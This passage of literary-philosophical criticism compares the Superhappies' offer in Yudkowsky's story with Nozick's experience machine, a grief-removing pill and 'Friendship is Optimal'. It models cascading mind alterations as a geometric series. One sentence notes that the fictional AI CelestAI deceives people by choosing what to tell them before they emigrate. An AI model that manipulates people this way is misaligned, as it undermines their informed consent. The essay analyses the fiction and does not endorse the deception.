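These results are weak evidence about the stories, because Nozick's machine deceives people about the world but leaves their desires alone. After merging with the Superhappies, people would still live in the real world, with real friends, and know exactly what had happened to them, but they would no longer feel pain and would want to eat infants. Emigrants to Equestria live in a simulation, but they know it is one, and many of the ponies they meet have minds of their own. CelestAI deceives people mainly before they emigrate,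 by choosing what to tell them. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine because its friendships are fake would not have that objection to Butterscotch, though they might object that CelestAI designed her to love David.

The pill is closer to the Superhappies' offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes it from the debate about Nozick because the choice between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation has little to do with reality. But Akon faces much the same choice, since a human without grief would still know that a friend had died. About half of people accept such a pill, so it isn't surprising that readers divide over the Superhappies. The comparison is rough, because the pill would affect only the person who chose it, and the Superhappies' offer also requires humans to eat infants.

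### Costs that the story leaves out

Readers who are comfortable with the offer may also be reacting to how Yudkowsky presents it. All The Tropes blames his appealing aliens, while another critic faults the story for never showing what altering human minds would involve. Someone who hasn't read Yudkowsky's essays on how easily a change can ruin human values sees the offer as ordinary human life without suffering, plus an unpleasant custom. The people who kill fifteen billion to avoid it then look narrow-minded and trigger-happy.

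In the scenario this critic thought more likely, the Superhappies would remove suffering, and the chemical changes would drive people insane, though happily so. To make them sane again, the aliens would have to change something else, but they would have no model to copy, because no human has ever lived without suffering. Losing shame and guilt would also make people more antisocial, so the aliens would have to remove aggression as well. Whenever they didn't know what to do, they would probably make humans more like themselves, and the result would be a Superhappy with a few human traits. The critic thought that more of humanity might survive if humans controlled the alterations.

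How far this would go depends on how many new problems each alteration causes. If every alteration makes r further ones necessary on average, the total is

1 + r + r² + ... = 1 / (1 − r),

provided that r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, removing pain leads to two alterations in all, and if it is 0.9, to ten. If r is 1 or more, the aliens never finish. Yudkowsky's story makes r look close to zero, while the critic evidently thinks it is at least 1. Jo Cameron, who has lived into old age with hardly any pain or anxiety, is some evidence for a low figure. But she grew up that way, and nobody had to rebuild an adult mind that had already learned to live with pain.

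The Normal Ending shows terrible harm, but nearly all of it comes before the operation, among people who would rather die than have it. The critic wanted a second part that followed the changed humans through one correction after another. This would make the Pilot much easier to sympathize with, but it would also make the reader's choice easier, since almost everyone would refuse an operation they had watched go wrong. Yudkowsky promises that the operation works, so readers have to decide whether they would still refuse it.
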